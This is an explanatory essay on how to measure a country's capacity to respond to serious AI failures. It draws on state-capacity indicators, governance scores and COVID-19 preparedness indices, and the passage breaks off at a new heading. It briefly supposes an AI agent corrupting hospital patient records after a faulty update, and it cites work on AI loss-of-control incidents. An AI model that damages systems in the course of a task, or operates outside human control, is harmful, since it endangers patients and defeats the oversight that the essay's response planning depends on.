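# Measuring Societal Capacity to Respond to Advanced AI Failures

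## What it means to measure a society's response to AI failures

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, such as collecting the taxes it sets, counting its population, and running its hospitals. Political scientists and economists have measured it for decades, and disaster researchers have built comparable scores for how well countries withstand floods and epidemics. A small group of researchers is now asking whether similar measures could show how well a country would handle a serious AI failure.

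An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm or nearly causes it. An AI failure is an incident that stems from the system's own behaviour or from the breakdown of its safeguards, and that is serious enough to call for a public response.

Suppose hospitals in two countries use an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks by itself, to maintain their computer systems. After a faulty update, the agent begins to corrupt patient records, and the fault spreads from hospital to hospital in both countries. One country recovers within a week, while the other takes months. What could an observer have measured a year earlier to predict which country would recover faster?

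### The timeline of a response

Any response has four moments: onset, when the failure begins to do damage; detection, when someone able to act learns of it; containment, when the damage stops spreading; and restoration, when services such as hospitals work normally again. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers the extreme case in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Its sequence is detection, verification, containment, removal of the threat and recovery, which closely follows the steps that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology set out for computer security incidents in 2012. The two additional steps, verification and removal, help explain why a response takes time. Officials have to establish that the alarm is real before they can contain the failure, and engineers have to remove the cause before restrictions are lifted, or the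 damage will resume.

The harm depends on how long each interval lasts and on how fast the damage grows within it. A simplified calculation for the hospitals makes the point. Let the fault start in one hospital, let detection take D days and containment a further C days, and let the hospitals then come back at a steady rate over R days. If the fault spreads at a growth rate g, the number of hospitals down at containment is N = e^(g × (D + C)), and the total loss in hospital-days is

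H = (N − 1)/g + ½ × R × N

The part before the plus sign is the loss up to containment, and the rest is the loss during restoration. For a fault that doubles its reach every day, g is about 0.69. For a fault that never spreads beyond the first hospital, the loss is D + C + ½R.

| Response | Hospital-days lost if the fault doubles daily | Hospital-days lost if it stays in one hospital |
|---|---|---|
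| Detection on day 2, containment on day 4, ten days of restoration | 102 | 9 |
| Detection on day 5, containment on day 7, ten days of restoration | 823 | 12 |
| The slower country, with detection one day sooner | 411 | 11 |
| The slower country, with restoration in five days | 503 | 9.5 |

If a fault doubles daily, detecting it one day sooner prevents more harm than shortening recovery by five days, but the reverse is true if the fault doesn't grow. Giving detection and recovery equal weight in a score therefore involves an assumption, probably unintended, about how fast AI failures grow. The right weights may also differ considerably between kinds of failure. Gruetzemacher warns that some losses of control could unfold faster than people can make decisions. In such a case, the outcome would depend on whether engineers had already installed an automatic cut-off, and hardly at all on how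 quickly a ministry responded.

The arithmetic also leaves out the harm that containment causes. Taking a system offline hurts the people who depend on it, and Gruetzemacher expects the response to the most severe incidents to impose extreme costs of its own. A government also does harm when it shuts down a harmless system after a false alarm, so speed alone would be a poor measure of a society's response.

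### Capacity, preparedness and performance

Capacity, preparedness and performance can differ in practice, though discussions of the subject often conflate them. Capacity is what a government could do with the people, money, knowledge and legal powers it has. Preparedness is what it has arranged in advance. Performance is what it does when a failure occurs. In the hospital case, a health ministry with forty security engineers has capacity. If it also keeps a list of which hospitals run the agent, a telephone number at the developer that someone answers at night, and a plan that staff have rehearsed, it has preparedness. Its performance is how long it took to respond, whether seven days or four.

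Disaster researchers define capacity somewhat differently. PreventionWeb, the United Nations' information service on disaster risk, includes leadership and social relationships as well as infrastructure and institutions. It adds that the capacity to cope requires resources and good management in normal times as well as during a disaster. This definition is useful because it shows that counting engineers is not enough. But its breadth makes it hard to ask whether countries with more capacity prepare more and perform better, which is the most important question for a measure. A rich state may have made no preparations, while a poor state may lack the people to carry out a well-rehearsed plan.

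People want to know how well a society will perform when an AI system fails, but performance can't be observed until a failure happens. Even then, it is hard to interpret. A country will appear to have performed very well if its hospitals happened to buy a different AI agent from the one that failed. Evaluators therefore have to account for luck and for how severely the failure affected the country before crediting its government with a good result.

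### Indicators, indices and two kinds of validity

No one can directly observe a society's ability to respond to AI failures, so researchers infer it from things they can observe. The terms they use come from the social sciences, and a driving test illustrates each one.

- An *indicator* is something observable that stands in for a quality that nobody can observe directly, as the number of times a learner stalls the car stands in for skill.
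- A *composite index* is a single score that combines several indicators, as an examiner adds up faults in steering, signalling and parking to reach one mark.
- A *latent variable* is an unobserved quantity that researchers estimate statistically from several indicators they assume it drives, as one might infer a learner's underlying skill from the way stalls, late braking and missed mirrors tend to occur together.
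- *Convergent validity* is the degree to which different measures of the same thing agree, as when an instructor and an examiner, judging separately, rank the same learners in the same order.
- *Predictive validity* is the degree to which a score recorded beforehand forecasts the later outcome it is meant to bear on, as when learners with high marks go on to have fewer crashes.

An index and a latent variable differ mostly in how their weights are set. The maker of an index chooses the weights and can be wrong about what matters. For a latent variable, a researcher estimates the weights from how strongly the indicators move together, and can end up with a very precise measure of something other than the capacity to respond to AI failures. That is most likely to be national wealth, because rich countries tend to have more of nearly everything an indicator might count.

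It is much easier to show that two measures agree than to show that either predicts how well a society will respond. A driving instructor and an examiner may agree perfectly because both reward neat parking, yet be unable to predict who will crash. Two rankings of countries can likewise agree without predicting how those countries will respond, particularly if both use the same underlying data. Testing such predictions for AI failures is not yet possible, because it would require scores recorded for many countries before a failure that affected them all. For now, the evidence has to come from exercises and from other shocks, such as pandemics, cyberattacks and natural disasters.

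### Why attention moved from models to societies

Most work on the risks of advanced AI has concentrated on the systems themselves, by testing them for dangerous abilities, training them to refuse harmful requests and limiting who may use them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which provides the framework for much of the later work on societies, calls these measures "capability-modifying" and gives several reasons why they cannot be enough. One is that the cost of training a model falls quickly, so more organisations can do it. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took an estimated $4.6 million or more of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3, and no government could comfortably supervise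 a list that keeps growing. Safeguards are also unreliable, because some developers leave them out, small teams can strip them from a model whose internal parameters are public, and thieves may steal a model. The measures can also restrict legitimate uses, since a model that refuses to discuss virology is less useful to a medical student.

Bernardi and colleagues propose adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and how far they have spread. They compare it to measures that limit the damage from climate change rather than cut emissions. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a later essay by one of the co-authors, adds the example of cars. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 while the number of vehicles kept rising, thanks to seat belts and airbags as well as speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving.

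Their framework follows a chain from the development of an AI capability to its spread, its use, an initial harm and the wider impact. Society can adapt by breaking this chain at three points. It can *avoid* the harmful use, *defend* against the initial harm once the use occurs, or *remedy* the consequences afterwards. For example, criminals might use AI to write convincing personal emails that trick a company's staff into giving up their passwords. The company can keep staff contact details off the web (avoid), train employees and restrict access to sensitive files (defend), or plant false documents among the real ones so that thieves cannot rely on what they steal (remedy). The framework also covers unintended failures. When institutions rely on AI for high-stakes decisions, the paper suggests limits on automation, audits and human approval and, if those fail, public agencies with the power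 to remove a harmful system from its role.

Deciding which of these to do, and when, requires a cycle of three steps. A society identifies and assesses the risks, identifies and assesses possible responses, then carries them out and measures whether they worked. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to keep this cycle going resilience. They stress how easily the last step stalls, citing smoking, where decades passed between a wide understanding of the dangers and effective measures against them. This matters for measurement because a country may score well on research into AI risk and still do nothing with it.

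Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define resilience differently in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, some nominated by over 30 governments and international bodies. They define it as a society's ability to resist a shock, absorb it while vital functions continue, recover, and adapt so that the next one does less damage. Against cyberattacks, for instance, regular checks for weaknesses help a society resist, isolating infected parts of a network helps it absorb the attack, offline backups help it recover, and reporting incidents to a competent body helps it adapt. This definition is closer to the timeline of a single failure, whereas Bernardi and colleagues describe a habit of learning over years. Anyone building an index has to decide which to measure, because a country could be good at one and poor at the other.

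Bengio and colleagues judge current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Protocols for responding to cyber incidents are fairly mature, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are much less so, and there is little concrete evidence that most measures work against harms from AI. The examples they list come from precedents outside AI. Research on disasters, climate and health suggests that resilience measures reduce vulnerability and speed recovery, which is a reason to expect some of these benefits to carry over to AI. Their example of Hurricane Sandy shows that scoring a country sector by sector can miss problems caused by dependencies between sectors. After the storm hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail disruptions kept airline employees from getting to work.

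By late 2026, quite different groups agreed on the need to look beyond the models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) should be expected to cause some incidents even with safeguards, and notes gaps in putting incident response into practice. In the United States, *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that AI is spreading through critical infrastructure faster than anyone can safeguard it.

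In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favour a broad portfolio of defences. Alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is only one part of it, and they call resilience the most neglected part today. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and capable models to stay widely available, but they think the pace of human and organisational change will determine how quickly the effects arrive. If they are right, the condition of a country's institutions is close to the most important thing to measure. Someone who expects superintelligent systems to overcome these human and organisational limits will see less reason to measure it. Some of the AI industry's strongest critics share that expectation, as Kapoor and colleagues observe, and would rather put the effort into slowing the technology down. Under either view,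 though, a country would want to be able to cope with failures like the hospital one, which can happen without superintelligence.

The claim that resilience is neglected is harder to check. Bengio and colleagues say the known investments in resilience are small compared with overall spending on AI, and cite seed grants from the UK AI Security Institute worth up to £4 million in total. They also report that the OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion, but technical solutions to AI resilience are only one of the causes the pledge covers, so the total is a poor guide to how much resilience will receive.

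In *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, Woollaston (2026) reports that British searches for "AI resilience" rose 4,500% in a year. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, worry that the term could become empty. They also take seriously the objection that talk of resilience shifts responsibility from the companies that create a risk to the people who must live with it. They therefore propose assessing companies too. A firm improves a society's ability to cope when it gives customers tools to monitor an AI agent, but it increases that society's exposure when its product spreads through critical infrastructure. In the hospital example, the outcome would depend on the developer's telephone line as well as on the ministry.

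### Who would use such a measure

Governments, funders and AI developers could all use a measure of this kind. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025), an early prototype, is meant for all three uses. These uses require different standards of proof.

A government looking for its own weak points needs the least evidence. If a review finds that no official has the authority to order a dangerous system offline, a minister can act on that without a statistical study, and a mistaken finding wastes some staff time. The individual indicators are useful for this purpose, provided that each has a plausible link to a faster or better response, while the overall score matters little.

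A funder also has to know that spending money to raise an indicator improves the capacity it is meant to measure. Once money is at stake, the indicator can rise without any improvement in capacity. For example, publishing a national response plan is cheap and raises a score that counts plans, even if no one has rehearsed the plan. A funder therefore needs evidence of cause and effect, and a measure sensitive enough to detect change over a few years.

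A measure of societal resilience needs the strongest evidence behind it when a developer uses it to decide whether to release a system, and with what safeguards. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that a model with some ability to carry out cyberattacks might be less concerning in a country that is resilient to them, and that low resilience might justify stricter refusals. An undeserved high score would be worse than no score, because people in that country would face a capable system with weaker protection. To justify such a decision, a score would need predictive validity for the particular risk in question, so a good record in epidemics would not be enough to relax safeguards against cyberattacks. Even a valid score would help only where the developer can set different terms for each country. A company that publishes a model's parameters cannot withdraw them or keep them out of the countries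 that are least prepared.

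## How political scientists and economists measure state capacity

Researchers have no agreed way to measure state capacity. Some use tax records, others use expert ratings, and a few count the censuses and registers that a government keeps. Each method captures part of state capacity but also reflects other factors, such as national wealth or a political preference for low taxes. Anyone who uses these methods to measure the capacity to respond to AI failures needs to know which other factors they reflect.

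Researchers distinguish several kinds of state capacity. Fiscal capacity is the ability to raise revenue. Legal capacity, as economists use the term, is the ability to enforce contracts and protect property, which does not by itself include the power to order a dangerous AI system offline. Administrative capacity is how well public agencies make policy, deliver services and regulate. It would probably matter most in the hospital example, because a ministry would have to find the affected hospitals and get them working again.

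### Tax data and fiscal capacity

The most common fiscal measure is total tax revenue as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Tax data are attractive because a government that can collect taxes can probably do other things as well. Hanson and Sigman point out in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (2021) that tax collection requires a government to reach its population, keep records, employ trustworthy collectors and pursue people who don't pay.

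The ratio of tax revenue to GDP can be a misleading measure of capacity. Once a state is capable, the amount it collects depends largely on what voters and politicians want, so a tax cut looks like a loss of capacity. The ratio also treats all taxes alike, although some are much easier to collect. Nearly any state can post officials at a port and charge duty on imports, but taxing incomes requires knowing what millions of people and firms earn and being able to check what they declare.

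For this reason, Rogers and Weller (2013), in *Income taxation and the validity of state capacity indicators*, prefer to divide income taxes on people and companies by the central government's total tax revenue. If two countries each collect 20% of GDP in taxes, but one gets 25% of that revenue from income taxes and the other gets 60%, they score the same on the usual measure but 0.25 and 0.60 on this one.

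Rogers and Weller calculated the ratio for 119 countries, using averages for 2006 to 2008. The mean was 0.35, and half of the countries fell between 0.22 and 0.46. The outliers were Brunei, Qatar and the United States. The United States probably scores high because the federal government leaves general sales taxes to the states, so income taxes make up most of what it collects. Brunei and Qatar probably score high because they tax the profits of oil and gas companies, which a government can do without knowing much about its population. A high score can therefore mean that a government levies few other taxes. Rogers and Weller also expect income tax figures to be missing most often for the weakest states.

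### Legal capacity and why it grows with taxation

In *Pillars of Prosperity* (2011), the economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson argue that a government which invests in either taxation or law has more reason to invest in the other. Suppose better courts would encourage enough lending and investment to raise national income from 100 to 110. A government able to tax 10% of income would gain 1 in revenue, while a government able to tax 30% would gain 3, so the second has a stronger motive to improve its courts. Better courts also strengthen the motive to improve tax collection, because better tax collection brings in more money when incomes are higher.

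Besley and Persson, like many economists, use revenue data to measure fiscal capacity. The work of courts is harder to count than tax receipts, so researchers often rely on judgements to measure legal capacity. The International Country Risk Guide, a commercial rating, gives a country up to three points for the strength and impartiality of its legal system and up to three for how well people obey the law. The World Bank's rule of law score combines perceptions of contract enforcement, property rights, the police, the courts and crime.

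A high score on either could mean that a hospital would win its case against the supplier of a faulty AI agent, perhaps two years later, but it would be little evidence of whether anyone could make the supplier act that night. And if fiscal and legal capacity strengthen each other over decades, as Besley and Persson argue, most countries will end up with a lot of both or little of either, and researchers will struggle to tell their effects apart.

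### Ratings of public administration

The best-known administrative measure is the World Bank's government effectiveness score, one of its six Worldwide Governance Indicators. It summarises what households, businesses and experts think of a country's public services, civil service and policymaking, and of the credibility of its government's decisions. The World Bank's *Government Effectiveness (GE)* lists every question behind the current score, including questions on the quality of the bureaucracy, roads and primary schools, satisfaction with public transport, and whether unreliable electricity holds businesses back. A few regional sources cover topics closer to emergency response. The Arab Barometer measures satisfaction with civil defence, and the Africa Integrity Indicators cover air safety monitoring and public warnings about epidemics. No question concerns AI, and the civil defence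 question affects only some countries' scores.

Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, set out the method that the World Bank adopted in December 2025. Its staff draw on 35 sources for the six indicators, covering more than 200 economies from 1996 to 2024. They convert each answer to a scale from 0 to 1 and average the answers within each source, so that a survey with thirty questions counts no more than a survey with one. They then assume that every source gives a noisy reading of the same hidden quantity:

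rating = α + β × (governance + error)

Here α and β adjust for differences in how sources score, since some raters are generous and some use only part of their scale. The typical size of the error, σ, also differs between sources. A source that tends to agree with the others gets a small σ and a large weight. The weight is 1/σ² divided by one plus the sum of 1/σ² over all sources available for that country.

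Suppose a country has three sources, two with a σ of 0.5 and one with a σ of 1. The values of 1/σ² are 4, 4 and 1, and the weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. If the adjusted ratings are 1.0, 1.2 and 0.2, and the world average is zero, the country's estimate is 0.90. The remaining 0.1 of the weight goes to the world average, which pulls the estimate slightly towards it. The standard deviation of the estimate is 1/√10, or about 0.32, and the 90% margin of error is 1.64 times that, or 0.52. The 90% range for this country is therefore 0.38 to 1.42, on a scale that runs from roughly −2.5 to 2.5.

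Before the revision, the World Bank set the world average to zero every year, so a score showed only how a country compared with others that year. The new method lets the average change over time. It also adds a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 represents an imaginary country with the worst possible answers from every global source and 100 represents one with the best.

The margins of error are one of the score's best features, because they show how imprecise it is. Averaged over the six indicators, just over 60% of country pairs in 2024 had scores that differed by more than the uncertainty. Between 2004 and 2024, only about 7% of economies had a statistically clear improvement and about 6% had a statistically clear decline. A funder would almost certainly be unable to see the results of a three-year programme in the score. The true margins may be wider still, because the model assumes that different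 sources make unrelated errors. Experts who read the same newspapers and know the same growth figures are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that expert judgements may overlap, and they exclude assessments that openly draw on existing ones. The World Bank itself advises that the scores are "often too coarse" to guide the design of specific reforms.

A narrower rating comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), an academic project that surveys experts on each country. One of its questions is whether public officials respect the law and apply it without bias. *The State Capacity Dataset*, by Hanson and Sigman, reproduces the scale, which runs from 0, where arbitrary or biased administration is "rampant", to 4, where it is very limited. V-Dem then combines the experts' answers using a statistical model that accounts for differences in how they use the scale.

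Impartiality would matter in an AI failure. If a regulator exempts a president's relative from a shutdown order, that person's system can keep running. But impartial officials can also be slow or unable to read a server log, and a biased state can be very good at getting people to do what it wants. V-Dem's rating measures how officials use power, so researchers who treat it as a measure of how much power officials have will sometimes be wrong.

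### Information capacity

A deeper problem with tax receipts and service ratings is that they describe what a state has achieved, and researchers then use them to explain what states achieve. Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues (2020), in *The Lay of the Land*, warn that such explanations risk being circular. If the measure of capacity includes vaccination rates, for example, a finding that capable states vaccinate more people follows partly from how capacity was measured.

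They suggest thinking of state capacity as the strength of the link between a decision and its intended result. In the hospital example, the decision might be an order to disconnect the AI agent, and the result would be the share of hospitals that do so. Researchers cannot measure this link by observing a single country, because they would need to know what would have happened without the order, but they can observe the resources that strengthen it. The most useful resources to measure, such as information, can serve many purposes and do not depend on what a particular leader wants.

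Brambor and colleagues therefore looked for five things: a regular census, regular statistical yearbooks, a civil register of events such as births and deaths, a population register, and a permanent statistical agency. From these they estimated information capacity for 85 states from 1789 onwards. The score measures how well equipped a state is to gather information about its population, but it can understate the capacity of a state that gets the same information by other means. Neither Britain nor the United States keeps a national population register, for example, yet few people would conclude that either government is unable to find its citizens. The five institutions are also old, and a state may keep an accurate register of births without knowing which of its hospitals use AI.

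The historical results suggest that information capacity is partly separate from fiscal capacity. Extensions of the right to vote were associated with increases in information capacity, but increases in political competition were not. Research on fiscal capacity has found a different pattern, and Brambor and colleagues conclude that different historical processes shaped the two. That would lend some support to giving a country several scores rather than one.

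### One score from 21 indicators

Hanson and Sigman made the most thorough attempt to test whether the kinds of capacity can be told apart. Their categories differ slightly from the economists'. They distinguish extractive capacity, which is close to fiscal capacity; coercive capacity, the ability to keep order and defend the territory; and administrative capacity. They have no separate category for legal capacity, and they treat the law and order rating as a sign of coercive capacity.

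They gathered 21 indicators for 1960 to 2015, mixing hard data with expert ratings because each has its own faults. The indicators include tax revenue, military spending, police numbers, census frequency, the age of the state, and several ratings of the bureaucracy. They left out measures of corruption, which they regard as a possible consequence of how a bureaucracy is organised, and avoided broad indices such as the World Bank's. The dataset has 94,135 data points. Many countries lack many of the indicators, but 99% of country-years (one country in one year) have at least six, and the median has 12.

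The model that connects the indicators to capacity is

x_kit = c_k + Σ_j λ_kj y_jit + ε_ki

In this equation, x_kit is the observed value of indicator k for country i in year t. The country's hidden level on dimension j of state capacity is y_jit, and λ_kj is how strongly the indicator responds to that dimension. The constant c_k is the indicator's value when every hidden level is zero, ε_ki is the error, and Σ_j sums the contributions of all J dimensions.

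Suppose capacity has a single dimension, the typical rating for bureaucratic quality is 2, and each extra unit of capacity adds 0.9 to the rating. A country rated 2.9 then appears to be one unit above the middle in capacity. If an extra unit of capacity adds almost nothing to the number of police officers, we can learn almost nothing about capacity from police numbers. But both the λ's and the y's are unknown, so Hanson and Sigman had to estimate them together from how the indicators vary across countries.

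They used Bayesian estimation, which starts with assumptions about the unknowns and revises them using the data. They first assumed that capacity followed a bell curve centred on zero. For nine of the indicators, including census frequency, they also assumed that more capacity means a higher value, because otherwise the computer could find an equally good solution with the whole scale upside down. The computer then explored possible values in five separate runs, or chains, each with thousands of steps, spending more time on values that fit the data well. This produced a range of plausible capacity levels for each country and year. Countries with missing indicators stay in the dataset, but their estimates are usually more uncertain.

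Hanson and Sigman tried models with one, two and three dimensions. The chains in a model of this sort should settle on the same answer, but they did so consistently only in the one-dimensional model. With more dimensions, they typically reached different answers. A more traditional statistical method produced several factors, but none clearly matched extraction, coercion or administration. Hanson and Sigman therefore published a single score for 177 states, called Capacity, which ranges from −2.31 to 2.96.

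| Indicator | Correlation with Capacity |
|---|---|
| World Bank rating of official statistics | 0.83 |
| Bureaucratic quality | 0.81 |
| Impartial public administration (V-Dem) | 0.80 |
| Law and order | 0.77 |
| Total tax revenue as a share of GDP | 0.66 |
| Information capacity | 0.66 |
| Income taxes as a share of tax revenue | 0.57 |
| Military personnel per person | 0.26 |
| Police officers per person | 0.03 |
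| Trade taxes as a share of tax revenue | −0.67 |

A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that one falls exactly as the other rises. Police numbers are useless as an indicator, possibly because weak governments hire more police when they feel threatened. An AI index that counted emergency staff could have the same problem. The figures also give only partial support to Rogers and Weller. Heavy reliance on customs duties is a good sign of a weak state, as they would expect, but the share of income tax is slightly less informative than the plain tax ratio they wanted to replace. All three tax measures helped to produce the Capacity score, so the comparison isn't independent.

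The one-dimensional result weakens the case for publishing separate fiscal, legal and administrative scores. Scores built from general indicators like these would mostly produce the same ranking, and many of the differences between them could be noise. Adding them together would count one underlying quality three times. The World Bank does publish six separate scores, but its staff decide in advance which questions belong to which score rather than deriving the groups from the data. Jiang and colleagues say that the six scores tend to be correlated.

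The result does not prove that capacity comes in only one form. The model may be part of why the dimensions are hard to separate, because when every indicator can depend on every dimension, different mixtures of the dimensions may fit the data almost equally well. The choice of indicators also matters. General ratings of a bureaucracy inevitably reflect many capacities at once, whereas a test of whether a ministry can reach every hospital within an hour might not. Brambor and colleagues' history is another reason for caution, because two capacities can develop for different reasons and still occur together in most rich countries today. Hanson and Sigman accept that states differ in what they do best, but they claim that real strength in one area usually requires some strength in the others.

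The single Capacity score correlates at 0.91 with the World Bank's government effectiveness score, but some agreement was inevitable because the two share several sources. A postal experiment offers better evidence that the score measures something useful. Researchers sent ten letters to undeliverable addresses in each of 159 countries and waited for the post office to return them. Whether the letters come back shows whether an organisation follows its own rules when nobody is watching. Among countries of similar wealth, one extra point of Capacity was associated with a return rate about 21 percentage points higher and with letters coming back 69 days sooner on average.

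Capacity in 1960 also predicted infant mortality in 2010. A country that scored one point higher in 1960 had about 12 fewer infant deaths per 1,000, after Hanson and Sigman controlled for its income in 1960, its average level of democracy and its tax revenue. This is a form of predictive validity, but for a process that took 50 years, whereas a government might have 50 hours to respond to a failing AI agent.

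### How measures can agree and still lead to different conclusions

At first sight, the choice between measures of state capacity makes no difference. Seven are particularly common: the World Bank's government effectiveness score, V-Dem's rating of impartial administration, an earlier version of Hanson and Sigman's score, the Quality of Government index, the Corruption Perceptions Index and two indices of state fragility. For 2005 to 2009, the correlations between pairs of them range from 0.70 to 0.94. Principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of measures that capture the most variation, attributes about 87% of the variation to a single component and less than 5% to the next.

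The measures no longer agree when researchers use them to answer a question. In 2008 Bäck and Hadenius reported a curved relationship between democracy and state capacity. In the least democratic countries, a little more democracy went with less capacity, while in more democratic countries it went with more. The Quality of Government index, which uses nearly the same data as their own measure, produces a similar result. With Hanson and Sigman's score, the curve disappears. With V-Dem's rating, it is inverted, so that democracy helps most in the least democratic countries. Carbone and Memoli also found a strong curve in a 2015 study, but only the two fragility indices reproduce it. Restricting the comparisons to the same countries makes little difference, so the disagreement comes from the measures themselves.

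Both findings can be true because every measure puts countries like Denmark near the top and countries like Somalia near the bottom, and those large gaps produce a high worldwide correlation even if the measures differ on most countries in between. Scores for the countries in between do differ. On a scale from 0 to 1, for example, Belarus in 2009 scored 0.84 on one of the fragility indices and 0.68 on Hanson and Sigman's measure, but 0.24 on government effectiveness and 0.13 on V-Dem's rating. The Belarusian state had firm control over society but a biased administration, so its score depended on which of these a measure was designed to capture.

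Statistical controls make the problem worse. Hanson and Sigman's score has a correlation of 0.79 with national income per person (on a logarithmic scale). Imagine a second measure that is just as closely tied to income and has a correlation of 0.80 with theirs. Once a researcher holds income constant, the correlation between the two measures falls to

(0.80 − 0.79²) / (1 − 0.79²) = 0.47

Much of the overlap between the two measures reflected wealth. Studies of state capacity usually control for income, since otherwise they might only show that rich countries do better. Controlling for income leaves the part of each measure on which the measures agree least. The same would happen in a study of AI failures, so a finding that rested on one measure of capacity would need checking against several others.

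### Three limits when the subject is AI

The companies that train the most capable AI systems are in a few countries with fairly similar scores. HistorySaid's *G20*, a table on a website that republishes official statistics, gives the following figures for government effectiveness. It dates them to 2025, but the World Bank's own series ends in 2024. The United States and China host most of the frontier developers, and the other four countries listed have companies or laboratories that train large models.

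| Country | Government effectiveness | World rank |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1.43 | 19 |
| South Korea | 1.41 | 20 |
| United States | 1.10 | 31 |
| France | 1.05 | 36 |
| United Kingdom | 1.02 | 38 |
| China | 0.68 | 53 |

All six are in roughly the top quarter of the world, though well short of Singapore, which leads HistorySaid's *China* ranking with 2.26. The gap between Canada and China is large enough to take seriously, but the 0.08 gap between the United States and the United Kingdom is too small. Even with nine sources as good as the better ones in the earlier example, a country's score would have a margin of error of about 0.27 in each direction. The British and American ranges would stop overlapping only if each country had about 420 such sources, and the World Bank has 35. A change of method or year can also shift a score by more than the difference between these two countries.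 Trading Economics' *United States* page, which appears to use the series from before the revision, lists the American score for 2023 as 1.22.

Government effectiveness scores are least informative about the countries where a government could most easily send officials to a frontier developer's offices. If Britain contained an AI failure in a week and the United States took a month, for example, these scores could not have predicted the difference. The explanation would have to be something more specific, such as whether officials had a current contact at the developer.

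A national score also averages over agencies that may have little in common, so a low score can hide capable ones. Hanson and Sigman cite Bersch, Praça and Taylor (2017), who describe an "archipelago of excellence" in Brazil, with capable agencies scattered through the state. Brazil's government effectiveness score is −0.76, which ranks 155th in the world, but it shares ninth place for crisis and risk management with countries including the Netherlands in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Blavatnik Index of Public Administration*. Türkiye, 123rd for government effectiveness, shares fifth place for crisis and risk management with Norway.

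The Blavatnik index covers fewer countries, and five of its six metrics for this theme concern cybersecurity, so these high ranks may reflect one good agency or one well-written strategy. But responding to a failing AI agent may be largely the cybersecurity agency's job, and if that agency is excellent, the state of the country's roads matters less. An evaluator would want to identify the organisations that would handle a given failure, then assess them and the weakest organisation they all depend on.

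Assessing individual agencies brings back a difficulty that Hanson and Sigman were trying to avoid. A government may have a weak AI office because it can't recruit and organise the staff or because it chose not to have a strong one, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Hanson and Sigman cite the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's distinction between a state's scope (how much it tries to do) and its strength (how well it does it). Fukuyama's example is the United States, whose government has a relatively limited scope but is very strong within it.

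The remedy depends on whether a state lacks capacity or has chosen not to use it. A strong state that has chosen not to regulate AI could change course fairly quickly by passing a law, for instance to create emergency powers over AI systems, and by moving skilled people from other agencies. In a weak state, the same law might have no effect. One way to tell the two apart is to look at comparable powers that the state does use, such as grounding aircraft or recalling medicines. The distinction matters little during a failure that lasts three weeks, however, if the necessary power would take three months to create.

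These objections apply most strongly to the countries that develop advanced AI. Most countries only use it, and for them general capacity may matter a good deal. Their governments will often be unable to inspect a foreign company's model or make the company repair it, but they can still respond through ordinary administration, which is closer to returning undeliverable letters than to AI research. They can find out which hospitals are running the model, tell them to disconnect it, send people to help, and keep patients alive in the meantime.

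The scores also differ much more among these countries. Within the G20, HistorySaid's figures run from 0.76 for Indonesia and 0.59 for India to −0.20 for Mexico and −0.42 for South Africa, and many of these gaps should exceed the margins of error. But the different measures of capacity disagree most in this middle part of the range. In 2009 Argentina scored 0.70 higher on one of the fragility indices than on the Corruption Perceptions Index, on a scale with a maximum of 1. An evaluator could still use general capacity to identify countries likely to need outside help if several measures agreed. COVID-19 deaths in countries with different government effectiveness scores provide one of the few large tests of whether general capacity also predicts performance in an emergency.

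## Whether preparedness scores predicted how countries fared in COVID-19

When COVID-19 appeared, almost every country already had a score for how well it could prevent, detect and respond to an epidemic. The virus reached nearly all of them within months, making the pandemic the largest test so far of a country-level index of this kind. An index for AI failures would have to cover roughly the same three abilities. Researchers still disagree about whether the scores predicted how countries fared, mainly because they disagree about how to count deaths and how to compare rich countries with old populations to poor countries with young ones.

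### Three ways to score a country's preparedness

The International Health Regulations of 2005 require countries to be able to detect, manage and report diseases that could spread across borders. Governments rate their own compliance every year using the World Health Organization's (WHO) States Party Self-Assessment Annual Reporting tool. The tool is meant to hold countries to their obligations, but governments have a reason to rate themselves generously.

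After the 2013 to 2016 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, WHO added the Joint External Evaluation. Outside experts visit volunteer countries, review 19 areas with local officials and rate the country's capacity in each. The government can then write a national plan to address the gaps and seek donor funding for it. According to Devex's *How did pandemic preparedness measures get it so wrong?*, WHO has used the evaluation to help more than 110 countries.

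The Global Health Security (GHS) Index scores 195 countries, whether or not they volunteer. Two American organisations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, first published it in October 2019, just before the pandemic. Researchers answer 140 questions from publicly available information, without visiting the countries. The answers feed into 34 indicators in six categories: prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the risk environment. The risk environment covers the conditions in which an epidemic would occur, such as political stability, government effectiveness, infrastructure and public confidence. *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic* lists the weights within each category. In the response category, emergency planning counts for 15.7%, emergency response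 operations for 16.8% and exercising the plans for 13.7%.

When an index is based on public documents, a government can get credit for a poor plan that it publishes and none for a good plan that it doesn't. The revised 2021 edition has 37 indicators. Its scores ranged from 16.0 to 75.9 out of 100, and the United States scored highest.

### Why better-prepared countries appeared to do worse

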